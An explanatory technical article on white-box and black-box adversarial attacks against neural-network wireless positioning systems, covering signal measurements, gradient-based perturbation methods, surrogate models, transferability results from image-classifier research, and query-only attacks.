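# White-Box and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Wireless Positioning Systems

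## How neural networks locate a device from radio signals, and how they can be misled

Wireless positioning estimates a device's location from the radio signals it sends or receives. Satellite navigation does this outdoors. Indoors and among tall buildings, where walls block satellite signals, engineers use Wi-Fi and cellular signals instead, and they increasingly use neural networks to calculate the location. As with image classifiers, a small deliberate change to the network's input, called a perturbation, can cause a large error in the estimated location.

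In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation with full knowledge of the target model, including its parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the parameters and relies on a surrogate model trained to imitate the target, on the target's outputs in response to queries, or on both. A perturbation that works on the surrogate is said to transfer if it also works on the target. Most published attacks on positioning networks are white-box, so their relevance to deployed systems depends on how effective they would remain without full knowledge of the model.

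### What a receiver measures

Received signal strength (RSS) is the power at which a receiver hears each transmitter, one number per transmitter. A phone within range of five Wi-Fi access points (APs, the fixed stations that devices connect to) has five numbers to go on. Power falls with distance, on average, in a way that Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Driven Channel Representation for Wireless Localization*, write as

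$$P_r(d) = P_r(d_0) - 10\,n\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{d}{d_0}\right) + X_\sigma$$

where $P_r(d)$ is the received power at distance $d$, $d_0$ is a reference distance, $n$ is the rate of loss in that environment, and $X_\sigma$ is random variation from obstacles. With $n = 2$, the value for empty space, doubling the distance costs about 6 decibels. A wall can cost as much, which makes a single reading weak evidence of distance. Xie and colleagues put the accuracy of RSS positioning mainly at the level of metres.

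Channel state information (CSI) is much richer. Wi-Fi and modern cellular systems divide a channel into many narrow frequencies, called subcarriers. On each subcarrier $k$ the transmitter sends a training signal $s_k$ that the receiver already knows. The receiver hears $y_k$ and divides:

$$h_k = \frac{y_k}{s_k}$$

Channel state information (CSI) contains one complex number for each antenna and subcarrier. The number's magnitude records how much the surroundings weakened or strengthened the signal, and its angle records how far they shifted the phase. The signal arrives by a direct path and by reflections, which add up differently at every frequency and antenna, so the pattern changes from place to place. A small Wi-Fi set-up with two antennas and 56 subcarriers yields 112 numbers per measurement, while a cellular base station with 64 antennas and 924 subcarriers yields 59,136. Receivers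 need CSI to decode data, so a network that carries traffic already has the data used for positioning.

Raw CSI rarely goes straight into a neural network. Poor synchronisation and hardware faults shift the phase in ways unrelated to position, so designers add a feature extraction step to remove these shifts. This step differs between systems, and an attacker who assumes the wrong one will compute gradients of the wrong function. Müller, Zumegen and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial and Temporal Generalization of CSI-based Neural Positioning*, discard the phase and scale the amplitudes to unit length. *CSI Obfuscation* (2025) converts the CSI into a time sequence and keeps the 13 time steps in which most of the power arrives. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Indoor Localization With Channel State Information Tensors*, build a 30 by 30 by 3 array, similar to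 a small colour image, with two layers of estimated arrival angles and one of amplitudes.

### From stored fingerprints to a network

Fingerprinting locates a device by comparing its RSS or CSI with earlier measurements from known locations. *Hybrid Neural Network-Based Indoor Localisation System for Mobile Robots Using CSI Data* (2025) describes the usual two stages. In the offline stage, surveyors take those earlier measurements and build a map from them. In the online stage, the system matches a new measurement against the map.

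The neural network replaces the matching step. Wang and colleagues give two practical reasons for this change. Earlier deep-learning systems needed a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, for every survey location, and the stored fingerprints could exceed a mobile device's memory. A single network trained on the whole survey avoids both problems, since it replaces the separate autoencoders and the system no longer needs the fingerprints after training.

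Networks differ in what they output. Wang and colleagues treat each survey location $t_i$ as a class. Their network gives each class a score $p_i$, and the estimate is the weighted average $\sum_i p_i t_i$. Other networks output coordinates directly, and training minimises the squared distance between estimated and true positions. Huang, Gönültaş and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep-Learning-Based Off-Device Wireless Positioning Systems*, lay a grid over the area and average over its points. An average of grid points cannot fall outside the grid, so no attack can push the error beyond the size of the area.

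Even without an attacker, these systems make errors, and published figures tend to understate them. Researchers usually split one set of measurements at random into training and test data, so the test data contains near-duplicates of the training data. Accuracy fell when Müller and colleagues withheld whole regions from training. It fell significantly when they trained on one week's data from an office and tested on another week's, although the network still did better than always guessing a fixed point near the middle of the training positions.

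### Who computes the location

*Neural Positioning Without External Reference* (2025) distinguishes on-device positioning, in which the device estimates its own location, from off-device positioning, in which the network operator infers the location from the signals the device transmits. A phone that gets its position from GPS uses on-device positioning. Operators generally cannot see that GPS position, which is one reason they are interested in off-device positioning.

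Who can attack depends on whether the position is computed on the device or off it. An on-device system works on what the device receives, so an attacker has to alter the signals on their way to the device or tamper with its software. Wang and colleagues assume software tampering and insert the perturbation while the device is assembling its CSI data. An off-device system usually works on the uplink, the transmission from the device to the infrastructure, so the device's owner can be the attacker. Huang and colleagues consider a user who wants to hide their location from the operator. *Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) considers an attack with much the same mathematics, in which someone outside a building wants its Wi-Fi network to place them inside.

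### How an attacker computes a perturbation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines an adversarial example as an input with a small, intentionally worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. The models in that paper sorted images into classes. A model that outputs coordinates has no classes, so the definition needs adjusting. The input stays close to a genuine measurement, while the estimated location moves far from the true one (an untargeted attack) or close to a false one that the attacker has chosen (a targeted attack).

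Write $x$ for the measurement, $f(x)$ for the estimated location, $p$ for the true location, $q$ for the chosen false one, and $\varepsilon$ for the most that any input number may change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues adds $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the gradient of the model's loss. With squared distance as the loss, the untargeted version is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \lVert f(x) - p\rVert^2\right)$$

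and the targeted version steps downhill towards $q$:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \lVert f(x) - q\rVert^2\right)$$

The gradient gives the rate at which the squared distance changes as each input number increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate and moves every input number by the full $\varepsilon$. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) uses the same plus and minus versions of this step on networks that recognise individual radio transmitters.

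Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. Adapted from the form in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the untargeted attack is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \lVert f(x^{t}) - p\rVert^2\right)\right)$$

where the projection $\Pi$ pulls any number that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. PGD can get stuck on a local peak, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that for image classifiers the starting point matters little. It can matter in positioning. Huang and colleagues maximise the distance from the model's own unperturbed estimate, since a device's true position may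 be unknown. At the unperturbed signal that distance is zero and so is its gradient, and an attack with this objective has to start somewhere else.

A transmitter can't change every input number separately, though both methods assume that the attacker can. If a device with one antenna scales its signal on subcarrier $k$ by a factor $\gamma_k$, it multiplies the channel value at every receiver antenna by that same factor. Xiao and colleagues therefore search for the best factors rather than the best values to add, still by following gradients.

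Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why following the gradient changes a model's output much more than shifting the inputs at random. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who shifts each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. Their expected effect is zero, and if all the weights have size $m$, their typical effect is about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. With 112 inputs, the attacker who knows the gradient therefore moves the output roughly ten times as far. The gap can be far smaller in radio experiments, because real networks are only partly linear and a transmitter can't control every input independently.

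### What the attacker has to know

Without the target's parameters there is no gradient to follow, and *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) gives this as the reason for turning to a surrogate. But parameters are only one of the things an attacker may or may not have. For a positioning system there are six:

- the parameters of the model;
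- its architecture, meaning the type, number and size of its layers;
- the training data, meaning the survey measurements and their locations;
- the feature extraction that comes before the model;
- the signal measurement that the model will receive during the attack;
- the target's answers to queries.

"White-box" and "black-box" each refer to a combination of these, and researchers define the combinations differently. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge, who may still be able to query it. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the feature representation. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), by Demontis, Melis and colleagues, the "black-box" attacker knows the feature representation but cannot send queries. Mądry and colleagues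 describe a transfer attacker who has the training data and a rough idea of the architecture, which would be grey-box under NIST's definitions. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks on image classifiers, subdivides them by whether the attacker can send queries, how much detail comes back, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data.

Work on adversarial images rarely discusses whether the attacker can see the network's input, because the attacker already has the image. In off-device positioning, the input is a signal measurement made at the receiver, and the attacker may never see it. Positioning studies differ in how much access to this measurement they assume the attacker has, and the labels "white-box" and "black-box" don't fully capture these differences.

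| Attack | Parameters | Architecture | Training data | Feature extraction | Signal measurement | Query answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, white-box | yes | yes | possibly | yes | yes | not needed |
| Wang and colleagues, black-box | no | no | small sample | yes | yes | yes |
| Xiao and colleagues, white-box | yes | yes | no | yes | no, uses a substitute | no |
| Xiao and colleagues, black-box | no | no | no | yes | no, uses a substitute | no |
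| Huang and colleagues, white-box | yes | yes | not needed | yes | yes | not needed |
| Huang and colleagues, transfer | no | unclear | no | yes | yes | no |

The white-box attacker in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues lacks the exact input to the model, which the black-box attacker of Wang and colleagues has. It instead uses the downlink CSI, which its device measures from the access point's transmissions. Every attacker in the table knows the feature extraction, including those labeled black-box. Which of the six items an outsider could obtain for a commercial service depends on what its operator publishes and what its interface returns.

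### Measuring an attack

The basic measure is location error, the straight-line distance $\lVert f(x) - p\rVert$ between the estimated and true positions. Papers report its mean, median or a high percentile. The choice matters because a few very large errors can raise the mean but barely change the median.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that pass a threshold, so it means very little unless the threshold is also given. Xiao and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful when the estimated location is within $d_{max}$ of the chosen false location, and an untargeted attack as successful when the estimate is at least $d_{min}$ from the true location. They set $d_{max}$ at 0.75 metres in a meeting room and 0.3 metres in a corridor, which is half the spacing between survey points in each case.

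The size of the perturbation needs a measure too. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) compares the altered measurement $x'$ with the original:

$$\mathrm{PSR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x' - x\rVert_2}{\lVert x\rVert_2}$$

Xiao and colleagues report a perturbation of about −18 decibels relative to the signal. Since $10^{-18/20} \approx 0.126$, the perturbation has about 12.6% of the signal's amplitude over the whole measurement, or 1.6% of its power. Wang and colleagues instead give $\varepsilon$ in the units of their CSI image, and Huang and colleagues hold the transmit power fixed and vary the length of the sequence that distorts the signal. Converting between these scales requires the original data.

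A transfer result on its own is hard to read. Suppose a surrogate attack produces an error of 65 centimetres. The white-box attack on the same target shows how much was there to be had, and Demontis and colleagues treat it as an empirical upper bound. A random perturbation of the same size, the random baseline, shows what an attacker achieves with no knowledge of the model at all. The share of the white-box advantage that survives the move to a surrogate is then

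$$\text{retained share} = \frac{E_{\text{transfer}} - E_{\text{random}}}{E_{\text{white-box}} - E_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $E$ is a location error from the same test, with the same summary statistic. A value of 1 means that the surrogate did as well as the real model, and 0 that it did no better than chance.

The indoor experiment of Huang and colleagues shows how much the random-perturbation baseline matters. The mean error was about 8 centimetres without an attack and about 63 with a random perturbation. The white-box attack added 5 to 6 centimetres to the random figure, and the transfer attack added 2 to 3. The transfer attack seems to keep some 95% of the white-box error, but the share falls to between a third and 60% once the random figure is subtracted from both. Random perturbation, which needs no model, causes most of the damage. The share is also imprecise, because the white-box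 advantage is only 5 or 6 centimetres and an error of one centimetre in the transfer result moves the share by nearly 20 percentage points. The share could even exceed 100%, since the white-box attack uses gradient methods, which do not guarantee the best perturbation.

For a fair comparison, a random perturbation should have the same power as the attack, but studies do not always ensure this. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026), a study of networks that decode radio signals, compares PGD with random noise of exactly equal power. Xiao and colleagues limit their optimised scaling factors to within 15% of 1 and test random factors with limits of 15%, 30% and 45%. The random factors with the 15% limit are somewhat too weak for a fair comparison. Factors spread evenly over that range give a PSR of about −21 decibels, while the optimised ones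 in the same room gave about −19. Random factors would need a limit of about 19% to match that.

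## Attacking an unseen model through a surrogate: the 2016 test on commercial image classifiers

Positioning researchers took their black-box methods largely from work on image classifiers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, using only the label that each model returned for an image.

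MetaMind, Amazon and Google each offered a service that automatically trained a model on data a customer uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. MetaMind's service took 36 hours to train a network that classified 94.97% of digits correctly, and the Amazon and Google models reached about 92%. The researchers could not see MetaMind's architecture, parameters or training method. But they had chosen the task and supplied the training data, so the targets were models made for the experiment that no other customer depended on.

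### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker with a large labelled dataset of the right kind can train a surrogate on that alone. Papernot and colleagues designed their attack for someone who has no such dataset. It starts from a handful of images and gets the labels from the target:

1. Collect a small seed set. One version used 150 images from the MNIST test set, which the target had not trained on. Another used 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, ten of each.
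2. Choose an architecture that suits the input, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send every image in the set to the target and record the label it returns.
4. Train the surrogate on the labelled set.
5. Make a new image from each existing one, add the new images to the set, and return to step 3.

The fifth step is called Jacobian-based augmentation. The Jacobian of a model is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. If $F$ is the surrogate and $\tilde O(x)$ is the label the target gave to image $x$, the attacker takes the row of the Jacobian that belongs to that label and computes

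$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\right)$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the step size $\lambda$ was 0.1. A pixel at 0.5 moves to 0.6 if brightening it raises the surrogate's score for that label, and to 0.4 if brightening it lowers the score. The calculation resembles FGSM, but here the attacker uses it to choose the next image to send to the target. The new images lie in directions in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, and the surrogate needs more examples there to copy the target well. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying the target with random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn from it, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit.

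The set doubles with each round, so $n$ seeds grow to $n\cdot 2^{\rho}$ images after $\rho$ rounds, and every image costs a query. A hundred seeds become 800 images after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. To keep the number down, the attacker can double the set for the first $\sigma$ rounds only, and after that augment just $\kappa$ randomly chosen images per round. The total is then

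$$n\cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho-\sigma)$$

With $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, ten rounds take 3,600 queries. A second refinement reverses the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds, because steps in a constant direction eventually push pixel values to the limits of their range. On a target network the researchers trained themselves, the basic surrogate matched 78% of the target's labels. Reversing the sign raised this to 89%, but using both refinements raised it only to 83%.

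After six rounds, the surrogate that started from MNIST images classified only 81% of digits correctly, and the one that started from trackpad drawings only 67%. This low accuracy mattered little because the attacker only needs the surrogate's output to change in roughly the same directions as the target's.

### How often the hosted models failed

Papernot and colleagues then ran FGSM on the surrogates, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and sent the perturbed images to the hosted models. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of them when the surrogate was built from MNIST seeds and 78.72% when it was built from trackpad drawings. For Amazon and Google, the researchers tried both a neural network surrogate and a logistic regression surrogate, a much simpler model that turns weighted sums of the inputs into class probabilities.

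| Queries used to train the surrogate | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression. At 800 queries, the logistic regression surrogate did nearly nine percentage points better than the neural network, and at 2,000 the two did equally well. Knowing the type of model seems to have saved the attacker some queries here without changing the outcome.

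Architecture made more difference in a test against a local target. With each pixel changed by at most 0.4, the target misclassified 76% of the images perturbed using a surrogate with its own architecture. For surrogates with eight other architectures, the rate was between 43% and 66%, and the three without convolutional layers had the lowest rates. Papernot and colleagues call the effect of architecture limited, partly because in a further test the rates for the other architectures levelled off at between 72% and 80% as the perturbation grew. A surrogate's accuracy did not reliably predict how well its attacks transferred. In an experiment with 43 kinds of traffic sign, attacks from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71% accuracy.

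These success rates include images that the models would have misread anyway, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for the other two. The study gives no baseline for random changes, but they are unlikely to explain much of the result. Under the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, changing 784 pixels along the gradient moves a model's output about 28 times as far as changing them randomly. No one can compute the retained share for the hosted models, because the white-box figure requires their parameters.

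In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) set a harder test by attacking Clarifai's commercial image-labelling service. They did not know its training data or type of model, and its labels differed from those of their surrogates. They computed perturbations on public networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, so they needed no queries to build a surrogate. They then submitted the altered images to Clarifai. Most of the untargeted attacks worked, based on the researchers' own judgement of whether the returned labels fitted the picture.

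For positioning, the nearest equivalent of Papernot's attack is the AdvLoc study by Wang, Wang and colleagues, who applied Jacobian-based augmentation to Wi-Fi measurements.

### A linear example with four access points

A small calculation shows how an imperfect surrogate can still be useful, and when it isn't. Suppose a system estimates a device's position along a corridor from the RSS of four access points, and near the device's true position the estimate changes by

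$$w = (0.5,\ -0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.4)\ \text{metres per decibel}$$

The attacker can change each RSS value by up to 2 decibels. A white-box attacker raises the first, third and fourth values and lowers the second, so that all four changes push the same way:

$$2\times(0.5+0.3+0.2+0.4) = 2.8\ \text{metres}$$

An attacker with a surrogate uses the signs of the surrogate's weights. If the surrogate has the wrong sign for the third weight, the third change pushes backwards and the shift drops to $2\times(0.5+0.3-0.2+0.4) = 2.0$ metres. If it has the wrong sign for the first weight, the shift is only $2\times(-0.5+0.3+0.2+0.4) = 0.8$ metres. In general, with a limit of $\varepsilon$ per input,

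$$\text{shift} = \varepsilon\left(\sum_i |w_i| \;-\; 2\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}} |w_i|\right)$$

so each wrong sign costs twice what that input would have contributed. The sizes of the surrogate's weights do not matter at all. A surrogate with weights of (5, −0.01, 1, 1) would be a terrible model of the system, and it would still give the full 2.8 metres.

An attacker with no model can pick the four signs at random. The average shift is then zero, since left and right are equally likely, but the root mean square shift is

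$$2\times\sqrt{0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.4^2} \approx 1.47\ \text{metres}$$

and one random choice in four moves the estimate by at least 2 metres. Measured against this baseline, the surrogate with the wrong third sign retains $(2.0-1.47)/(2.8-1.47)$, or 40%, of the white-box advantage, although it achieves 71% of the white-box shift. The surrogate with the wrong first sign does worse than guessing.

| Attacker | Shift | Share of white-box shift | Retained share |
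|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 2.8 m | 100% | 100% |
| Surrogate wrong about the third sign | 2.0 m | 71% | 40% |
| Surrogate wrong about the first sign | 0.8 m | 29% | −50% |
| Random signs | 1.47 m (root mean square) | 52% | 0% |

Random signs do well here because there are only four inputs. With 112 equally weighted inputs, even a surrogate with a third of its signs wrong would easily outperform random signs.

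### Why models share weaknesses

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that transfer rates in practice range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. Papernot and colleagues looked for the cause in the signs of the gradients, which FGSM uses. They compared the signs for each surrogate and its target over the 10,000 MNIST test images and found far more agreement than chance would produce. The agreement was strongest at the centre of the image, where the digit is, and grew as the surrogate trained. Surrogates whose attacks transferred less well agreed with the target on fewer pixels.

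Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for the effect. Let $\ell$ be the target's loss and $\hat\ell$ the surrogate's, and let $\varepsilon$ now limit the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each input. If the loss is close to linear over that distance, a transferred attack raises the target's loss by

$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \ell\rVert_2\,\cos\theta$$

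where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the target's gradient sets how much damage any attacker could do. The cosine gives the fraction that the surrogate attack achieves, and for a white-box attack it equals 1. In the corridor example, reversing the third weight and leaving the others as they are gives a cosine of 0.85, while reversing the first gives 0.07.

Demontis and colleagues also measured a third quantity, which depends only on the surrogate. It is how much the surrogate's loss at a given input varies when they retrain it on a new sample of the same kind of data. A complicated model's loss can have many small bumps that come from its particular training sample. An attack that climbs one of those bumps raises the surrogate's loss but not the target's.

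To test this, they trained target models on 5,900 images of the digits 8 and 9 and surrogates on 5,900 different ones, without querying the targets. The cosine correlated with the ratio of black-box to white-box error, as the formula predicts. Simpler surrogates, whose training penalised large weights more heavily, had steadier losses, and attacks built on them transferred better on average. These surrogates did about as well with a fifth of the data. Experiments on Android malware gave similar results. Both tasks had two classes, and many of the models were much simpler than a modern neural network.

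In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many different perturbations two models have in common. For each image, they looked for mutually perpendicular directions that all fooled the source model. If each direction must achieve at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the effect of following the gradient exactly, there can be at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them. For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, they found about 44 per image, of which about 25 also fooled the other network. For two convolutional networks, the numbers fell to 15 and 2. Even so, a random mixture of the directions found for the convolutional source fooled the second network 63% of the time.

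The researchers also measured how far an image has to move before a model classifies it differently. In the direction of the attack, the first network's decision boundary was an average of 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was an average of 0.32 from the first. Their perturbations had a length of 5. Because the boundaries are so close together, an attack that goes well past one has usually crossed the other too, which helps explain why larger perturbations transfer better.

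None of this explains why separately trained networks should end up so similar. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the similarity to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

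It is robust if it remains useful after the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the rules allow:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Many features that help predict a photograph's class, such as faint textures, are not robust, because a small perturbation can reverse them. Training optimizes for accuracy, so a network learns these features along with the robust ones. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses one of these features fools both networks.

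In their main experiment, they took training images, perturbed each one slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. For example, a picture that a person would still see as a dog could now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images reached 63.3% accuracy on normal test images from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

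To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a similar dataset built from one network's perturbations. That network's attacks more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the dataset. Five architectures is a small sample, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran constructed, which do not transfer and from which a new network cannot learn to classify. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes a different part of the account, arguing that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones.

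The explanations are compatible. Demontis and colleagues describe the slope of the loss close to the input, Tramèr and colleagues describe the boundaries further out, and the shared features proposed by Ilyas and colleagues would make both similar across models. All three explanations also imply that attacks should fail to transfer between models that rely on different features, even when both models are accurate and easy to attack. Tramèr and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial example. They altered two central pixels in images of the digits 3 and 7 so that the product of the two values revealed the digit. A linear model can't use a product, so it kept relying on the rest of the image, while a quadratic model relied on the two pixels. Small perturbations fooled each model, but neither model's perturbations worked on the other, whereas more than 60% had transferred before the alteration.

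*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives further evidence that the surrogate and target need a common input for an attack to transfer. Perturbations of the image transferred between classifiers, but perturbations of a network's internal representation mostly did not, because each network encodes the image differently. In positioning, a surrogate that uses amplitudes and a target that uses arrival angles have less in common than two image classifiers do.

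Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of five ImageNet networks were almost at right angles, with cosines close to zero, yet untargeted attacks transferred well among them, which is hard to reconcile with the gradient explanation. The number of inputs may partly explain this. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and a random direction has a typical cosine of only about 0.003 with the gradient, so a cosine of 0.05, though close to zero, would be about twenty times better than random. The perturbations were also large enough that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the whole path from that image to the perturbed one. When Liu and colleagues plotted the networks' decision boundaries around an image, the boundaries lined up well, as Tramèr's measurements would suggest. A small cosine would be much less useful against a positioning network with 112 inputs,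 because a random direction already has a typical cosine of about 0.09.

### Why a chosen false answer transfers less often

Liu and colleagues compared untargeted and targeted attacks on 100 images. With a single surrogate, 61% to 95% of untargeted attacks fooled another network. Targeted attacks produced the attacker's chosen label in 0% to 4% of cases, and larger perturbations did not help.

The paper's plots suggest why it is easier to make several networks misclassify an image than to make them all assign it the same chosen label. Each network classified an image correctly within a limited region around it, and these regions had similar outlines across networks, so an image altered enough to leave one region had usually left the others. Farther out, the networks disagreed about which wrong label applied. At most 21 of the 1,000 labels appeared in the plotted flat slices of input space.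 An attacker who wants a specific label has to reach a small region whose position differs from one network to the next.

A positioning network that outputs coordinates has no regions of this kind, but a targeted attack still needs a more accurate surrogate than an untargeted one. In the corridor example, suppose the attacker wants to move the estimate 2.8 metres, and the surrogate has the right sizes for all four weights but the wrong sign for the third. The surrogate predicts an exact hit, but the real estimate moves 2.0 metres and misses the target by 0.8 metres. That would be a considerable success for an untargeted attack, but the targeted attack fails, even with the 0.75-metre tolerance that Xiao, Huang and colleagues allowed in their meeting room. In two dimensions, the attacker has to get both coordinates right with the same perturbation.

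### Making attacks transfer better

A many-step attack such as PGD does very well on the model it was computed on but can transfer worse than single-step FGSM, because it fits the perturbation to details that only the surrogate has. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) compares this to overfitting. In this analogy, the perturbation corresponds to the model, the surrogates to the training data, and transfer to performance on new data. Techniques that help models generalise should therefore also help attacks transfer.

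Momentum is one of these. Instead of following the current gradient alone, the attack keeps a running total $g$ that carries over a fraction $\mu$ of the earlier directions:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x_t)}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell(x_t)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

A bump in the surrogate's loss that affects only one or two steps then has little influence on the final direction.

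*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) describes an attack that varies the input image before each gradient calculation. At each step, with probability $p$, the attack resizes the image at random and pads it back to full size. The perturbation has to work across all these versions, so it depends less on how the surrogate handles any one of them. A higher $p$ raises success on unseen models and lowers it on the surrogate. Resizing makes little sense for a list of RSS values or a CSI measurement, so an attacker on a positioning system would need another kind of variation, such as added measurement noise.

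An ensemble attack looks for one perturbation that fools several surrogates at once. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, this helped targeted attacks most. They computed perturbations on four networks and tested them on the fifth. The attacker's chosen label appeared in 11% to 46% of cases, compared with at most 4% with a single surrogate, although the perturbations were also about a third larger. At least 94% of untargeted ensemble attacks succeeded, and they needed smaller perturbations than attacks using a single surrogate. The Clarifai service returned a label close to the attacker's choice for 18% of the targeted images from an ensemble and 2% of those from a single network.

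Methods have improved much since then. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. The results below are for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images, using the convolutional network ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. Each pixel value could change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional networks, while ViT is a vision transformer with a very different architecture.

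| Attack | On the surrogate itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Plain many-step attack | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| With momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

MEF looks for perturbations whose close neighbours work almost as well, so that a small difference between two models barely weakens the attack. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image. The plain many-step attack almost always fooled the surrogate but fooled the vision transformer only 7.5% of the time. OPS raised that rate to 90.6% with the same surrogate and perturbation limit. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect the choice of attack more than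 the target's robustness, including in positioning studies that transfer plain FGSM or PGD perturbations.

The gains were smaller against a network trained on adversarial examples, whose error rate rose from 39.7% under the plain many-step attack to 60.9% under OPS. Wang, Ge and colleagues also found that several newer methods, whose inventors had compared them with weak alternatives, did no better than older ones. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing can reduce transfer when the surrogate is a robust model.

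### Attacks that only ask questions

An attacker who can query the target does not need a surrogate. Some query attacks use the scores that a model assigns to each class. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced HopSkipJump, which needs only the final label. As described in *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, HopSkipJump first adds random noise to the image until the label changes. It then runs a binary search between the original and the noisy image to find the boundary where the label switches. There it tries many small random changes and uses the resulting labels to estimate the gradient direction. It takes a step using that estimate, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original image, and repeats the process.

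HopSkipJump works on the target directly, so it loses no effectiveness in transferring from a surrogate. However, it needs new queries to the target for every input, whereas an attacker who has already built a surrogate can perturb any number of inputs without contacting the target until the attack itself. Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump needs significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks.

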